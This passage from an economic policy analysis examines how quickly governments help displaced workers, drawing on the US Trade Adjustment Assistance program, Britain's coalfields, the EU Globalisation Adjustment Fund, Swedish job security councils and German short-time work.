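The department had too few people for this. The law provided no money for implementation, so the department paid new staff out of its general management budget and hired most of them in July. Training an investigator takes about six months. The office reached full capacity in January 2010 with 61 staff, roughly double the earlier number, but many of the temporary recruits left when they found permanent jobs. Processing times had fallen substantially by the end of September 2010.

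An example with invented numbers shows why a short surge can cause such a long delay. An office receives 100 petitions a month and can decide 100. For three months it receives 300 a month, then 100 again. By the end of the third month, 600 petitions are waiting, so a new one takes six months to reach the front. The backlog stays at 600 until the office expands. If capacity doubles at the end of month eight, the office can reduce the backlog by 100 a month and clear it by the end of month 14. Processing times from a quiet year are therefore a poor guide to the wait after a concentrated shock.

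### New kinds of help started more slowly

The 2009 expansion built on a system that already handled petitions. The department had a harder task in August 2002, when Congress created wage insurance for older workers and gave the department a year to set it up. The department issued formal guidance to states on August 6, 2003, the same day that workers could first apply.

Most states still had no working program at the end of that year. According to GAO, one state could not easily adapt its UI payment system to the new benefit. Another state's system could not issue checks to anyone recorded as employed, but workers had to have a job to receive wage insurance, so the state had to make the payments outside its normal system.

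Help for whole communities took even longer. When Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with Canada and Mexico in 1993, it created the Community Adjustment and Investment Program to offer loans, loan guarantees and grants in counties that lost jobs because of the agreement. Leibenluft cites a GAO report from 2000 that found it took over three years to write the program's guidelines and begin paying out. The program eventually received less than $45 million.

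Congress had again acted before the job losses, so nearly all of this delay came from setting up the program. Individual workers faced shorter delays under the same legislation. Their version of TAA used the existing petition system and gave the state 10 days to make a preliminary ruling and the Department of Labor 30 more to make a final one.

### When Congress noticed the China shock

Congress voted in 2000 to make China's low tariff rates permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson circulated drafts of their first major study of the local damage from Chinese imports before publishing it in 2013. Measured from China's entry to that publication, recognition took about 12 years, and the import surge had leveled off by then.

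But Congress expanded TAA without waiting for the economists. It acted in August 2002, eight months after China joined the World Trade Organization, when most of the job losses had yet to happen. The expansion was mainly a political bargain, since Democrats wanted a better program in return for their votes on the president's authority to negotiate trade deals. The law doubled the annual limit on training funds to $220 million and shortened the time limit for deciding petitions to 40 days, but it still excluded service workers.

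The 2009 law was the first expansion that Leibenluft attributes partly to the effects of Chinese imports, with the recession as the other reason. It covered service workers for the first time and treated workers whose plants had moved to China the same as those whose plants had moved to Mexico. These changes came seven years and five months after China joined the World Trade Organization.

The delay therefore varied a great deal among people affected by the same shock. A furniture worker in Hickory whose factory closed in 2003 because of imports could petition at once and might have received a decision within six weeks. Service workers whose jobs went abroad that year could not qualify, and the rules did not change until six years after their layoffs.

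The wider coverage expired in February 2011, and for eight months new petitions fell under the 2002 rules. Department of Labor records show that states had to run both versions of the program at once during those months. Congress restored most of the 2009 rules in October 2011 and told the department to reconsider the petitions it had denied in the meantime, which limited the harm to a delay. The restored rules were due to expire at the end of 2013. The last renewal, in June 2015, covered service workers until June 30, 2021, so they were eligible for at most 12 of the program's 60 years, with gaps.

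A new program of grants for communities lasted an even shorter time. The Senate passed a version in 2002, but negotiators removed it from the final bill. Congress enacted one in 2009 and had repealed it by 2012.

### The lapse since 2022

The 2015 law scheduled the program to shrink and then shut down. According to the Congressional Research Service, the program returned to narrower rules on July 1, 2021. Service workers lost eligibility, workers whose jobs had moved abroad mostly had to show that the jobs had gone to a country with a free trade agreement, and the cap on training money fell from $450 million to $220 million. A year later, the Labor Department could no longer certify any workers.

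Congress has had several chances to renew the program. The House passed extensions in November 2021 and February 2022 as part of much larger packages, but the bills the Senate passed left them out. Another House bill followed in 2023 and a Senate bill in 2025. The latest bill, from Representative Linda Sánchez of California, would revive TAA for seven years, according to her office's *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026). LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), lists 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and no action since the House sent the bill to committee on the day she introduced it.

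People have kept applying since the program closed. The Department of Labor had 28 petitions awaiting a decision when the program closed, 995 by December 2024, and 1,147 12 weeks later. In May 2025 the department shut down its online petition system, so applicants now send petitions by fax or email.

The program still has a small budget for people who qualified before the closure. Sen. John Fetterman's office warned in *Fetterman, Colleagues Push to Revive Successful Program and Defend American Workers* that their benefits would disappear in 2026. However, the Department of Labor has asked Congress for $28.8 million for TAA in fiscal year 2027, down from $50.3 million in 2026, which suggests it expects to keep paying some of them.

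If Congress revived the program, help would not resume immediately, because the Department of Labor would first have to hire investigators and spend about six months training them. The department decided roughly 3,600 petitions in fiscal year 2010. At that pace it could clear the March 2025 backlog in about four months, but it would need a staff like the one it had in 2010. Many of the people named in the oldest petitions lost their jobs more than four years ago and have presumably found other work, retired or given up looking.

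### An estimate of the delay

The table lists these episodes in order of length. The 2009 expansion appears twice because the length of the delay depends heavily on which shock the law was responding to. For both entries, the end date assumes that a petition filed on the first day took the average of 153 days.

| Episode | Start | First help | Delay in years | Where most of the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
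| GAO's example of a petition | Company closes, March 2003 | State can contact workers, August 2003 | 0.4 | Claim |
| 2009 expansion, counted from the recession | December 2007 | About October 2009 | 1.8 | Recognition and decision |
| NAFTA community program | Law passed, 1993 | First funds paid out | More than 3 | Start-up |
| Lapse of TAA | July 2022 | None by December 2026 | 4.4 so far | Decision |
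| Original program | Law passed, October 1962 | First approval, November 1969 | 7.1 | Claim (the cause test) |
| 2009 expansion, counted from China's entry to the World Trade Organization | December 2001 | About October 2009 | 7.8 | Recognition and decision |

A reasonable low estimate of the delay is half a year, for a program that already covers the people who lose their jobs and has enough staff to serve them. In GAO's example, the first TAA payment came due about six months after the closure.

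The middle estimate is 3 years, for cases in which the government has to create a program or substantially widen one. This is roughly the median of the table if the 2009 law is counted once, with its delay measured from the start of the recession. If the delay is measured from China's entry into the WTO instead, the median is above 4 years, so 3 may be slightly optimistic. The high estimate is 8 years, for a shock that mostly hits people whom existing programs exclude, when Congress is slow to notice or unwilling to act.

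These numbers are rough. They rest on five episodes, all involving one program in one country, and the episodes are not independent, because the same political disputes over trade ran through most of them. People who never got help have no delay to measure, so the average wait leaves them out and makes the program look faster than it was.

The start dates are open to dispute as well. The biggest tariff cuts under the 1962 law, agreed in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, began to take effect only in 1968. Counted from then, the delay before the first approval was under two years. For China, the delay could be understated, since its exports had been growing quickly since the early 1990s. If the shock is dated to 1991, the 2009 expansion came about 18 years after it began.

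The most serious doubt is that the past delays may reflect what governments chose to do, not how fast they could act. The Tariff Commission's later decisions under the same law indicate that it could have approved petitions before 1969. The Reagan administration rejected claims because it wanted a smaller program. Since 2022 Congress has had bills ready to pass and an agency that knows how to run the program. A government that wanted to move quickly might take much less than 3 years.

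Congress and the White House both wanted the 2009 expansion, and the department already ran the program, but the office still took 11 months after the law passed to reach full capacity. So political will might have removed most of the longer delays, but not the time needed to expand the office.

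## Reach and effect: whom the program helped and how much

The waiting times for TAA describe only the people who eventually got help. Judging what the program did for displaced workers as a group also requires measuring its reach, meaning the share of the people harmed who received help, and its effect on those who did. A program can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a course that doubles its graduates' pay but admits 50 people a year has a large effect and almost no reach, while job-hunting tips mailed to every laid-off worker reach everyone but probably change little.

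### How many people got help

Leibenluft compares the 2 million jobs that the China shock may have eliminated with the number of workers TAA covered between 2004 and 2006, which averaged about 130,000 a year. Fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Comparing these annual figures with the 2 million overstates the gap, because the 2 million is a total for several years. Measured against annual losses of 210,000 to 290,000 jobs, the number of workers covered was about 45% to 62% of the number of jobs lost, and the number entering training was at most 17% to 24%.

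Even these shares overstate the program's reach in most respects. TAA also covered people who lost jobs to imports from countries other than China, so some of the 130,000 don't belong in the comparison. Being covered meant only that a certified petition included a worker's job. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) explains that the number on each petition was an estimate for a three-year window and assumed every laid-off worker would take up the program. In one respect the shares understate the program's reach, because employers cut some of the 2 million jobs by not replacing people who retired, and nobody needed TAA for those.

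*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), a large evaluation led by the research organization Mathematica for the Department of Labor, provides a better measure of who used the program. About half of eligible workers received a significant service, such as training, income support, wage insurance or a tax credit for health insurance. That share ranged from 30% or less in some states to more than 80% in others. Nearly all participants (93%) got income support, but only about half of participants, or about a quarter of all eligible workers, got training paid for by TAA.

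If half of covered workers took part, perhaps 23 to 31 people received substantial help from TAA for every 100 jobs lost to Chinese imports. The number of workers certified rose to about 280,000 in fiscal year 2010, the most since 1980, but by then the import surge was leveling off.

### Why eligible workers missed out

Workers could get TAA only if someone filed a petition. Hyman obtained the records of about 84,000 petitions filed between 1974 and 2016. Groups of workers filed 38% of them, companies 36%, and unions and state career centers 13% each. In the cases he analyzed, the approval rate was 22 percentage points higher for company petitions than for career center petitions, other things equal. A worker's chances of getting TAA therefore depended partly on whether the employer that laid her off was willing to file.

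GAO found that late worker lists and short enrollment deadlines shut some people out even after certification. Brookings' *Displaced workers need more than what economists are suggesting*, a commentary that draws on research in job centers around the country, adds that the letters telling workers about the program were often in technical language. It also says the training, usually a two-year college course, was a poor match for people who wanted to get back into a good job quickly. Many had been out of school for years and either doubted they could cope in a classroom or saw little practical use in the material. They also had mortgages to pay and children to look after.

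Apprenticeships and on-the-job training might have suited them better, but these made up less than 1% of TAA enrollments between 2000 and 2016, according to Hyman's figures. In the commentary, one middle-aged man says that after his employer moved production to Mexico, he sold all his belongings, including his classic cars, before he accepted that he would have to go back to school. An enrollment deadline a few weeks after certification is too early for someone in his position.

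About 70% of participants told Schochet and colleagues that they had applied because they were interested in training or schooling. Some of the half who didn't participate presumably found work quickly and didn't need TAA, so a 50% participation rate doesn't mean the program failed everyone else.

### What replaced the lost wages

Displaced workers who got nothing from TAA could still get help from other programs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) estimated how government payments responded to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, again by comparing commuting zones. In this earlier study they measured exposure in dollars of imports per worker. The table shows how much annual payments per resident rose for each additional $1,000 of exposure.

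| Type of payment | Rise per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| TAA | $0.23 |
| All government transfers | $57.73 |

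The figures for medical benefits, unemployment insurance and TAA are too imprecise to rule out no change. TAA grew by a larger percentage than any other program, but it started from almost nothing, and in 2007 it paid out only about $2 per US resident. It accounted for 0.4% of the total rise in transfers. Disability benefits rose 36 times as much in dollars, and the estimates imply that roughly one in ten of the people who lost employment went on to receive them.

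The same $1,000 of exposure reduced wage income by $549 a year per working-age adult. There are about 1.4 residents for every working-age adult, so $58 per resident is roughly $81 per working-age adult, or 15% of the lost wages. Households received less than that in cash, because medical benefits go to doctors and hospitals.

The imbalance grew over time. Autor and colleagues (2021) estimate that by 2019 each percentage point of exposure had raised annual transfers by $257 per resident. Social Security and Medicare made up $201 of that, or 78%. Medicaid and income assistance for poor households barely changed, even though incomes had fallen.

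Social Security and Medicare dominated because they were large permanent programs that people could join without showing why they had lost their jobs. A furniture worker in her sixties could draw her pension early, and a younger one with a bad back could apply for disability benefits. But to qualify, people generally had to retire or show that they were medically unable to work. Kennedy had wanted to emphasize adjustment, but most of the extra public money went to people who had left the workforce.

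### Did the training work?

Early evaluations of TAA were discouraging. Leibenluft describes a Mathematica study that concluded the services "did little to mitigate" the losses of people who began receiving benefits in 1976. Mathematica's next study, of participants in the late 1980s, found that training had no substantial effect on earnings in the first three years. In 2011 Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no evidence that the program improved employment overall, although they estimated that training itself raised the chance of finding work by 10 to 12 percentage points. People who sign up for training may be more motivated than those who don't, or may have worse prospects, and either difference would distort all such comparisons.

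The law entitled every certified worker to TAA, so Schochet and colleagues could not solve this problem with random assignment. Instead, they took participants in 26 randomly chosen states, covering petitions certified between November 2005 and October 2006, and matched them with similar workers outside the program. These workers had claimed UI after losing manufacturing jobs in the same areas at about the same time, but no certified petition covered them. The closest matches were chosen using a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given age, sex, earnings history and local job market would be a TAA participant. The researchers then refined the match using interview data on education, health, union membership and time in the old job. The main results compare 2,054 participants with 1,796 matched workers, interviewed on average a little over four years after their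 UI claims.

| | TAA participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Received education or training | 66% | 27% |
| Average weeks spent in it | 49 | 6 |
| Gained a credential or degree | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

Participants got far more training than the comparison group, but it had brought them little benefit by the end of the study. They earned much less in the first two years, when many were in class. The gap then narrowed, but in the fourth year they still earned about $3,300 less. Only 37% of those who had trained for a particular occupation were working in it. Participants' total income was also lower, even with TAA payments included.

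Mathematica's cost-benefit analysis, as Leibenluft reports, put TAA's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. That figure includes participants' lower earnings and the cost of government services, but not any benefit TAA might have had by making freer trade policies easier to pass.

The Department of Labor's procedures created something close to a random experiment. Supervisors assigned petitions mainly according to which investigators had room for another case, and some investigators approved many more petitions than others in the same industry. Two groups of furniture workers with equally strong cases could get different decisions if one petition went to a stricter investigator. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of all their other petitions that they approved, and used it as an instrument for approval. After he accounted for industry and investigators' specialties,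 a 10-percentage-point increase in leniency raised the chance of approval by about 6 percentage points. Leniency had almost no relationship to workers' earlier pay or other characteristics, as one would expect if assignment was effectively random.

Hyman linked the petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Workers with approved petitions gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years after the decision they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

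In areas with high unemployment, approval also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. These effects are large, given how few people in exposed areas moved in response to the China shock. Job search and relocation allowances made up less than 0.1% of the program's spending, so they can't explain the effects. Hyman thinks training widened the range of employers who would hire these workers.

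The yearly gain faded, and by the tenth year workers with and without approval earned the same. Hyman found this fading only in states where training was short, and he suspects that the skills went out of date. Between 2001 and 2007, trainees' most common target jobs included medical assistant and nursing aide, but also computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator.

Hyman estimates that TAA returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on the money invested, counting the cost of training, income support and lost work against the earnings gains. He regards this as a low estimate, partly because the $50,000 gain is an average over everyone with an approved petition, including people who never used the program. But averaging over nonparticipants also makes the result harder to believe. If half of the group took part and the others gained nothing, the average participant would have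 gained about $100,000 over ten years, in a sample with average earnings of roughly $19,000 to $23,000 a year. Vocational courses rarely raise earnings that much. The study's design makes a positive effect credible, but the exact size is much less certain.

### Wage insurance for older workers

Wage insurance avoids some of these problems because it pays people to take a job now instead of preparing for a better one later. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the national program by comparing workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age for the benefit. These two groups are otherwise similar, so a sudden change in outcomes at 50 is probably due to wage insurance. According to Leibenluft's summary, eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, then the effect faded to nothing. Eligibility also raised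 total earnings over four years by $18,000. The government got back more in revenue than it spent on the program.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, compared workers aged 45 to 49 with those aged 50 to 54. It covered 2,030 people, nearly 70% of whom had no education beyond high school. About 30% of the older group received wage insurance, against 5% of the younger group, some of whom qualified when they turned 50. Wage insurance got people back to work sooner but did not lead them to better-paid jobs. The older workers were more likely to have a job during the first three years. After that, the two groups' employment rates were about the same, and the older group's earnings relative to what they had made before were similar or slightly lower.

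Both age groups could also use TAA's training, and most of the younger workers did. The study therefore compares people who could choose wage insurance with people who mostly trained, and it doesn't measure how either group would have fared without help. The two groups ended up in similar positions, so if training raises long-run earnings as much as Hyman's 2018 paper suggests, wage insurance may do so too. If training does little, the Virginia results show only that wage insurance does no worse than training.

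### Why the evaluations disagree

The two large studies of TAA as a whole differ most obviously in how long they followed workers. Hyman had ten years of data. Trainees in the Schochet study spent an average of 54 weeks in training and 89 weeks in the program in total, which left them only a little over two years to benefit before the study ended.

This can explain only part of the disagreement. Hyman found that the yearly gains shrank to nothing by the tenth year, so the larger gains must have come earlier, and some should probably have appeared by year four. But Schochet and colleagues found that participants were still $3,300 behind in year four.

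The Great Recession probably accounts for more of it. The people in the Mathematica study lost their jobs mainly in 2005 and 2006. Their matched counterparts mostly went back to work before the recession, while many trainees finished their courses and started looking for jobs during it. Even well-trained people could have been unable to find an opening then. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011, so they include both good and bad years.

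The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. Income support began after UI ended, and 93% of participants drew it, so almost all of them had been out of work for months. The comparison group included people who had found a job within weeks, which makes TAA look worse than it was. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had also used up their UI, participants were more likely to have a job by the end of the study and earned about the same. This comparison may make TAA look too good, because some participants might have found work sooner if TAA had not given them a reason to wait. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

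Hyman avoids the problem by comparing all workers covered by approved petitions with all those covered by rejected ones, whether or not they used the program. But his estimate applies to borderline petitions, where the outcome depended on which investigator handled the case. His sample consists mainly of workers from stand-alone factories, often in rural areas, and leaves out Michigan and Ohio. The workers in his sample may have had more to gain from training than the average TAA participant.

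Age may matter too. In the Mathematica study, younger participants lost the most in the first two years, because they trained the most, but from the middle of the third year they were no longer clearly behind. Older participants stayed behind throughout. Training costs about the same at 58 as at 30, but a 58-year-old has far fewer years to recover the money, which is why Congress created wage insurance for older workers.

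Together, the studies suggest that TAA training probably raised earnings for many workers in ordinary times, at a considerable cost, but helped people who finished it during a recession much less. The evidence for wage insurance is more consistent but covers only older workers.

### Effects on voting and trade politics

TAA was also supposed to reduce opposition to trade, and Leibenluft summarizes three studies that tested whether it did.

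Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had rejected more of the workers who applied for TAA. He also checked whether officials had rejected more applicants in counties that leaned Democratic, and found that they had not.

Using 25 years of data, Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful TAA petitions later filed fewer requests for tariff protection. Rejected petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in counties with higher TAA approval rates, in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election.

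The three results are in the same direction, but approval rates also reflect what kind of employer a county had and who filed the petitions, and either could have affected how people voted. The effects were also modest. A program that reached perhaps a quarter of the people harmed could hardly have changed national politics much. A rejection may also have angered people who would otherwise have expected no help.

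### Would earlier help have worked better?

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Schochet and colleagues, who repeated their analysis using only participants certified before they lost their jobs. These participants did not have to wait for a decision after the layoff, yet the estimated effects were very similar to those for all participants. If the wait for certification had been the main reason TAA did badly, this group should have done noticeably better.

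This is weak evidence, though, because income support still could not start until unemployment insurance ended. Workers whose petitions were approved before the layoff may also have differed from the rest, for example because their employers gave more notice. And they finished training in the same recession.

Most participants had not waited very long. About half used a service within six weeks of becoming eligible, and 27% had filed their UI claim more than 90 days before they became eligible. But these figures include only people who eventually took part, so they would leave out a worker who gave up on TAA after five months and took a warehouse job.

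Other research gives more reason to help people quickly. Leibenluft cites a large body of work showing that long spells of unemployment do lasting damage to people's earnings and health, even after they find another job. To shorten those spells, help would have to arrive while people were still unemployed.

Delay would remove most of the benefit of wage insurance, because the insurance affected employment almost entirely in the first two or three years. The middle estimate of the response delay is 3 years. If a government took that long to create such a program, many of the first people displaced would already have taken a lower-paid job or stopped looking. A late payment might still compensate them, but it could no longer affect how soon they went back to work.

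Training is more complicated, because its value also depends on the state of the economy when people finish. A worker who lost her job in June 2006 and immediately started a 54-week course would have finished in the summer of 2007, before the recession. With a year's delay, she would have finished in the middle of it. If she had been laid off at the bottom of a recession, the same delay would have hurt her less, because there would have been few jobs to return to. People who start training early also know less about which occupations will grow, and the fading gains in Hyman's study suggest that many trainees chose skills that did not hold their value.

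Earlier help would therefore probably have done more for TAA's reach than for its effect on each trainee. Participation ranged from under 30% to over 80% across states under the same federal law, so there was room to raise it. If quicker notification and simpler enrollment had raised the national rate from 50% to 80%, 60% more people would have received help, even if the help worked no better. However, none of these studies shows how much of the difference between states came from speed. The extra participants would also have included more people with little interest in going back to school, who might have gained less from it than those who signed up on their own.

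## Slower and faster responses to job loss in other programs

TAA required workers to prove that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and Congress repeatedly changed or suspended the program as part of wider bargains over trade. Other governments have helped displaced workers without those complications. If their help also came late, better rules for TAA would not have fixed its delays.

### The British coalfields

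The British coal industry employed 237,000 people in 1980 and has since almost disappeared. According to *The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024), miners struck for a year in 1984–85 but failed to stop pit closures, and the last large deep mine closed in December 2015. *Regenerating the English Coalfields* (2009), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, puts England's losses after 1981 at 124 of 130 pits and 193,000 of 200,000 jobs. Coal had provided more than a quarter of men's jobs in the affected communities, many of which were rural and had few other employers.

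*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) estimates that miners earned 80% to 90% less one year after losing their jobs, and still earned significantly less fifteen years later. Their total loss, with later years discounted, was four to six times their previous earnings.

Public money for the places they lived in came slowly.

| Year | What the government did | Years since the strike ended |
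|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Committed £200 million to regeneration, after a new round of closures in 1992 | 8 |
| 1996 | Launched the National Coalfields Programme to find new uses for old pit sites | 11 |
| 1999 | Launched the Coalfields Regeneration Trust to give grants to community projects | 14 |
| 2004 | Launched the Coalfields Enterprise Fund to invest in small local companies | 19 |

The length of the delay depends on the starting point, as it did for TAA. The 1993 money came only a year after the 1992 closure program, but a minister in the next government told Parliament it fell short of what was needed (Hansard, 1998). General regeneration programs and European grants had reached some coalfields earlier.

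Spending the money took longer still. By March 2001, the government had committed about £126 million of a budget of more than £380 million for the old pit sites, according to a written answer in Hansard (2001). The program was meant to take ten years but was on course to take twenty. Its managers had underestimated how much work the land needed, and new environmental laws added to it. The enterprise fund took five years to set up, three years longer than similar funds. Talks with a private bank failed, and the government appointed a fund manager who lacked the necessary financial accreditation.

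Recognition delay explains little of this wait. The government owned the coal industry until 1994, so it almost certainly knew about the closures. It could also have identified the places at risk. The coalfield map it used in 1998 consisted mostly of wards (small electoral districts) where at least 10% of employed men had worked in coal in 1981. Researchers drew the map in the 1990s, but the data was much older. Most of the wait was decision delay, followed by a long start-up delay.

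In the meantime, many people went onto incapacity benefits, which Britain pays to people whose health prevents them from working. It is hard to say how many were former miners because, as Fothergill and colleagues explain, many of the early claimants were, but competition for the remaining jobs then pushed less healthy people from other occupations out of work. By 2008, the English coalfields had about 246,000 incapacity claimants, 12% of England's total, but only about 8% of its population. People in the US also went onto disability benefits after the China shock.

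Most of the former miners have now reached pension age, but the coalfields still have fewer people in work than the rest of Britain.

| 2023, except where stated | Former coalfields | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Official unemployment rate | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Employment rate, ages 16–64, excluding students | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| Share of people aged 16–64 on incapacity benefits | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| Employee jobs per 100 residents aged 16–64 (2022) | 57 | 75 |

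A trigger that compared local unemployment with the national rate would not activate in the coalfields today. The official measure counts only people who have recently looked for work and can start soon, so it leaves out most people on incapacity benefits. Fothergill and colleagues cite an estimate that adds those who would probably have jobs in a fully employed economy. It puts the 2022 rate at 7.3% of working-age adults there and 5.8% nationally.

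Some places did recover after their pits closed. Aylesham in Kent lost its pit in 1987, and Maerdy in South Wales lost its in 1990. By 2021, 76% of working-age adults in Aylesham had a job, compared with 71% across England and Wales and 53% in Maerdy. The Kent coalfield was small, so there were still jobs in neighboring towns. In South Wales, pits closed in one town after another, and Maerdy is also far from any city.

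It's unclear how much difference faster regeneration would have made. The National Audit Office found that since 2002–03 the coalfields had gained about 8,000 more jobs than national trends would predict, which is a small number compared with the jobs lost. Most of the fall in official unemployment had come by 2000, before the programs were properly under way.

### Former factory cities in six countries

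The coalfields may have been unusually hard to help, because mining towns grew up wherever the coal was. Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli (2023), in *The World's Rust Belts*, studied a broader group of 1,993 cities in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They define a former manufacturing hub as a city whose share of jobs in manufacturing was in the top third for its country when the country's manufacturing employment peaked. They count a hub as recovered if its total employment grew at least as fast as the national average from that peak until 2010.

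By this measure, 34% of hubs recovered. Germany had the highest share, 47%, and the United States had the lowest, 17%. If a city's dependence on factories made no difference to its later growth, we would expect about half of the hubs to beat the average. German hubs therefore did about as well as other cities in their country, while American hubs did much worse.

The countries are not fully comparable because American hubs had about two more decades to fall behind. Factory employment peaked in the 1970s in the United States and in the 1990s in Germany, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on the Decline and Recovery of Rust Belt Cities*, a summary of the study.

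The cities that recovered had more educated workers. In the two decades before the peak, cities with many graduates grew no faster than cities with few. Afterwards they pulled ahead, and the gap widened over time. Graduates might have chosen cities with better prospects, so Gagliardi and colleagues used an instrument, the driving distance to the nearest college that already existed decades before the peak. They estimate that each extra percentage point in the share of workers with a degree raised employment growth by about 3 percentage points per decade. This part of the study excludes Japan, which lacks reliable early data. Cities with more graduates lost about as many factory jobs as the others, but added more jobs in services that employ educated people.

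This agrees with the contrast between Raleigh and Hickory in the China shock. It also suggests that fast help can do only so much for a place, because a government can send checks within weeks, but a new college might take decades to change who lives and works in a town. The study counts jobs, so it doesn't show whether the original factory workers got any of the new jobs.

### The European fund with a layoff threshold

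The European Union created the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 to help pay for retraining, job-search support and allowances after mass layoffs. Like TAA, it has a cause test, which originally required the layoffs to be linked to changes in world trade. But national governments apply to the fund, not workers, and there must be a minimum number of layoffs.

A government can apply once layoffs reach that number, but nothing starts automatically. The fund has a spending ceiling but no annual budget of its own, so the EU has to find the money for each case separately. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have to approve every payment. The European Court of Auditors measured the average approval time in *Has the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund delivered EU added value* (2013).

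| Step after a government applies | Weeks |
|---|---|
| European Commission assesses the application | 15 |
| Commission departments consult each other and adopt a proposal | 15 |
| Parliament and Council approve the money | 7 |
| Commission formally decides to pay | 4 |
| Total | 41 |

An earlier Commission study, cited in the European Parliament's *Uitkering van geld uit het Europees fonds voor aanpassing aan de Globalisering*, found an average of 212 days, or about 30 weeks, from application to payment. The two studies probably covered different cases.

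Neither figure includes the time before the application. Under the original rules, a government could count a single company's layoffs over four months and then had ten weeks to apply. Someone who lost her job at the start of the four months could wait about 27 weeks for the application and another 41 for the decision, nearly 16 months in all. Nokia closed its phone factory in Bochum, Germany, in mid-2008, and the EU paid its contribution in December 2009.

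Germany was already supporting the Nokia workers during those 18 months, and 73% of the EU money in that case went on income support. The European Court of Auditors concluded that governments would have paid for such support anyway. Income support made up a third of the fund's spending across all cases, so for that third, the delay affected national treasuries more than workers. Delay could do more harm to the extra training and advice that countries offered only because of the fund.

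The long procedure also changed very few decisions. The Commission rejected one of the 114 applications it received by the end of 2012, and governments withdrew nine. Parliament and the Council approved every proposal the Commission sent them. The checks may have discouraged weak applications, but an automatic rule would have led to nearly the same payments several months sooner.

Some governments avoided the fund. The United Kingdom identified 18 sets of layoffs that might have qualified but never applied. Several countries preferred the European Social Fund, a larger and permanent EU program for employment and training, which covered up to 85% of costs instead of 50% or 65%. Some also found it quicker to use.

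The EU has twice lowered the number of layoffs needed to qualify for its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. The threshold fell from 1,000 workers to 500 in 2009, when the EU also temporarily accepted layoffs caused by the financial crisis, and is now 200. Since 2021, the fund has covered large restructurings whatever their cause. But governments submitted only 18 applications between May 2021 and the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Evaluation* (2025). That is about 5 a year, compared with about 20 a year up to 2012, though a severe recession in the earlier period probably explains part of the difference. Starting in 2024, the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million (in 2018 prices) because demand was low and other needs were pressing.

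The EU made it easier to qualify for the fund, but Parliament and the Council still have to approve each case, so the fund remains a poor way to deliver emergency help.

### Help that starts before the job ends

Sweden's job security councils avoid most of these steps. Employers' associations and unions run them under collective agreements. The first, for private-sector office workers, began in 1974, and a similar body for blue-collar workers followed in 2004. Employers pay in a share of their wage bill every year, traditionally around 0.3%, so the money is available before anyone loses a job.

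A worker can usually contact a council as soon as her employer gives notice of redundancy. Swedish law requires one to six months' notice, depending on how long she has worked there. During that time she still draws her wage and can see an adviser, apply for jobs and plan any training. The council needs to know that she is losing her job, but not whether imports, software or a fall in sales caused the loss. With six months' notice, she may get help before she is out of work, so the response delay as measured here can be negative.

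Collective agreements cover most Swedish workers, and in 2022 the government added a public service for people outside them. The councils work best for people with steady jobs, since someone whose temporary contract runs out may get no notice of redundancy. Most displaced workers in Sweden find another job within a year, but the councils' effect is hard to measure because there is no obvious comparison group of similar workers who got no help.

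German short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*, is meant to prevent layoffs. When orders fall, an employer can cut its workers' hours and report this to the Federal Employment Agency, which then covers 60% of the take-home pay the workers lose, or 67% for those with children. A worker without children who normally takes home €2,000 a month and has her hours cut in half would get roughly €1,000 from her employer and €600 from the agency.

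The employer pays both amounts through its normal payroll and claims the agency's share back later. Workers don't have to file a claim, and a backlog mainly delays the company's reimbursement. The money comes from unemployment insurance contributions, and the agency had about €26 billion in reserve at the start of 2020.

Parliament still had to act that spring, but only to loosen existing rules. On March 13, 2020, it passed a law that let the government open the scheme to companies where a tenth of the staff had lost pay, instead of a third. The change applied from March 1. By April, nearly 6 million people were on short-time work, about four times the 2009 peak.

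Short-time work suits temporary losses of work, and the agency normally pays only if it expects hours to recover. Paying a company to keep people whose work has gone for good only postpones the layoff. The AI company Anthropic (2026) notes in a policy framework that tax credits for keeping staff could preserve jobs during a shock but could also prop up unproductive firms. Germany has a separate version for permanent job cuts, in which workers move to a "transfer company" for up to a year of support, training and job search. The Nokia workers in Bochum went through one.

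### The 2020 emergency programs in the United States

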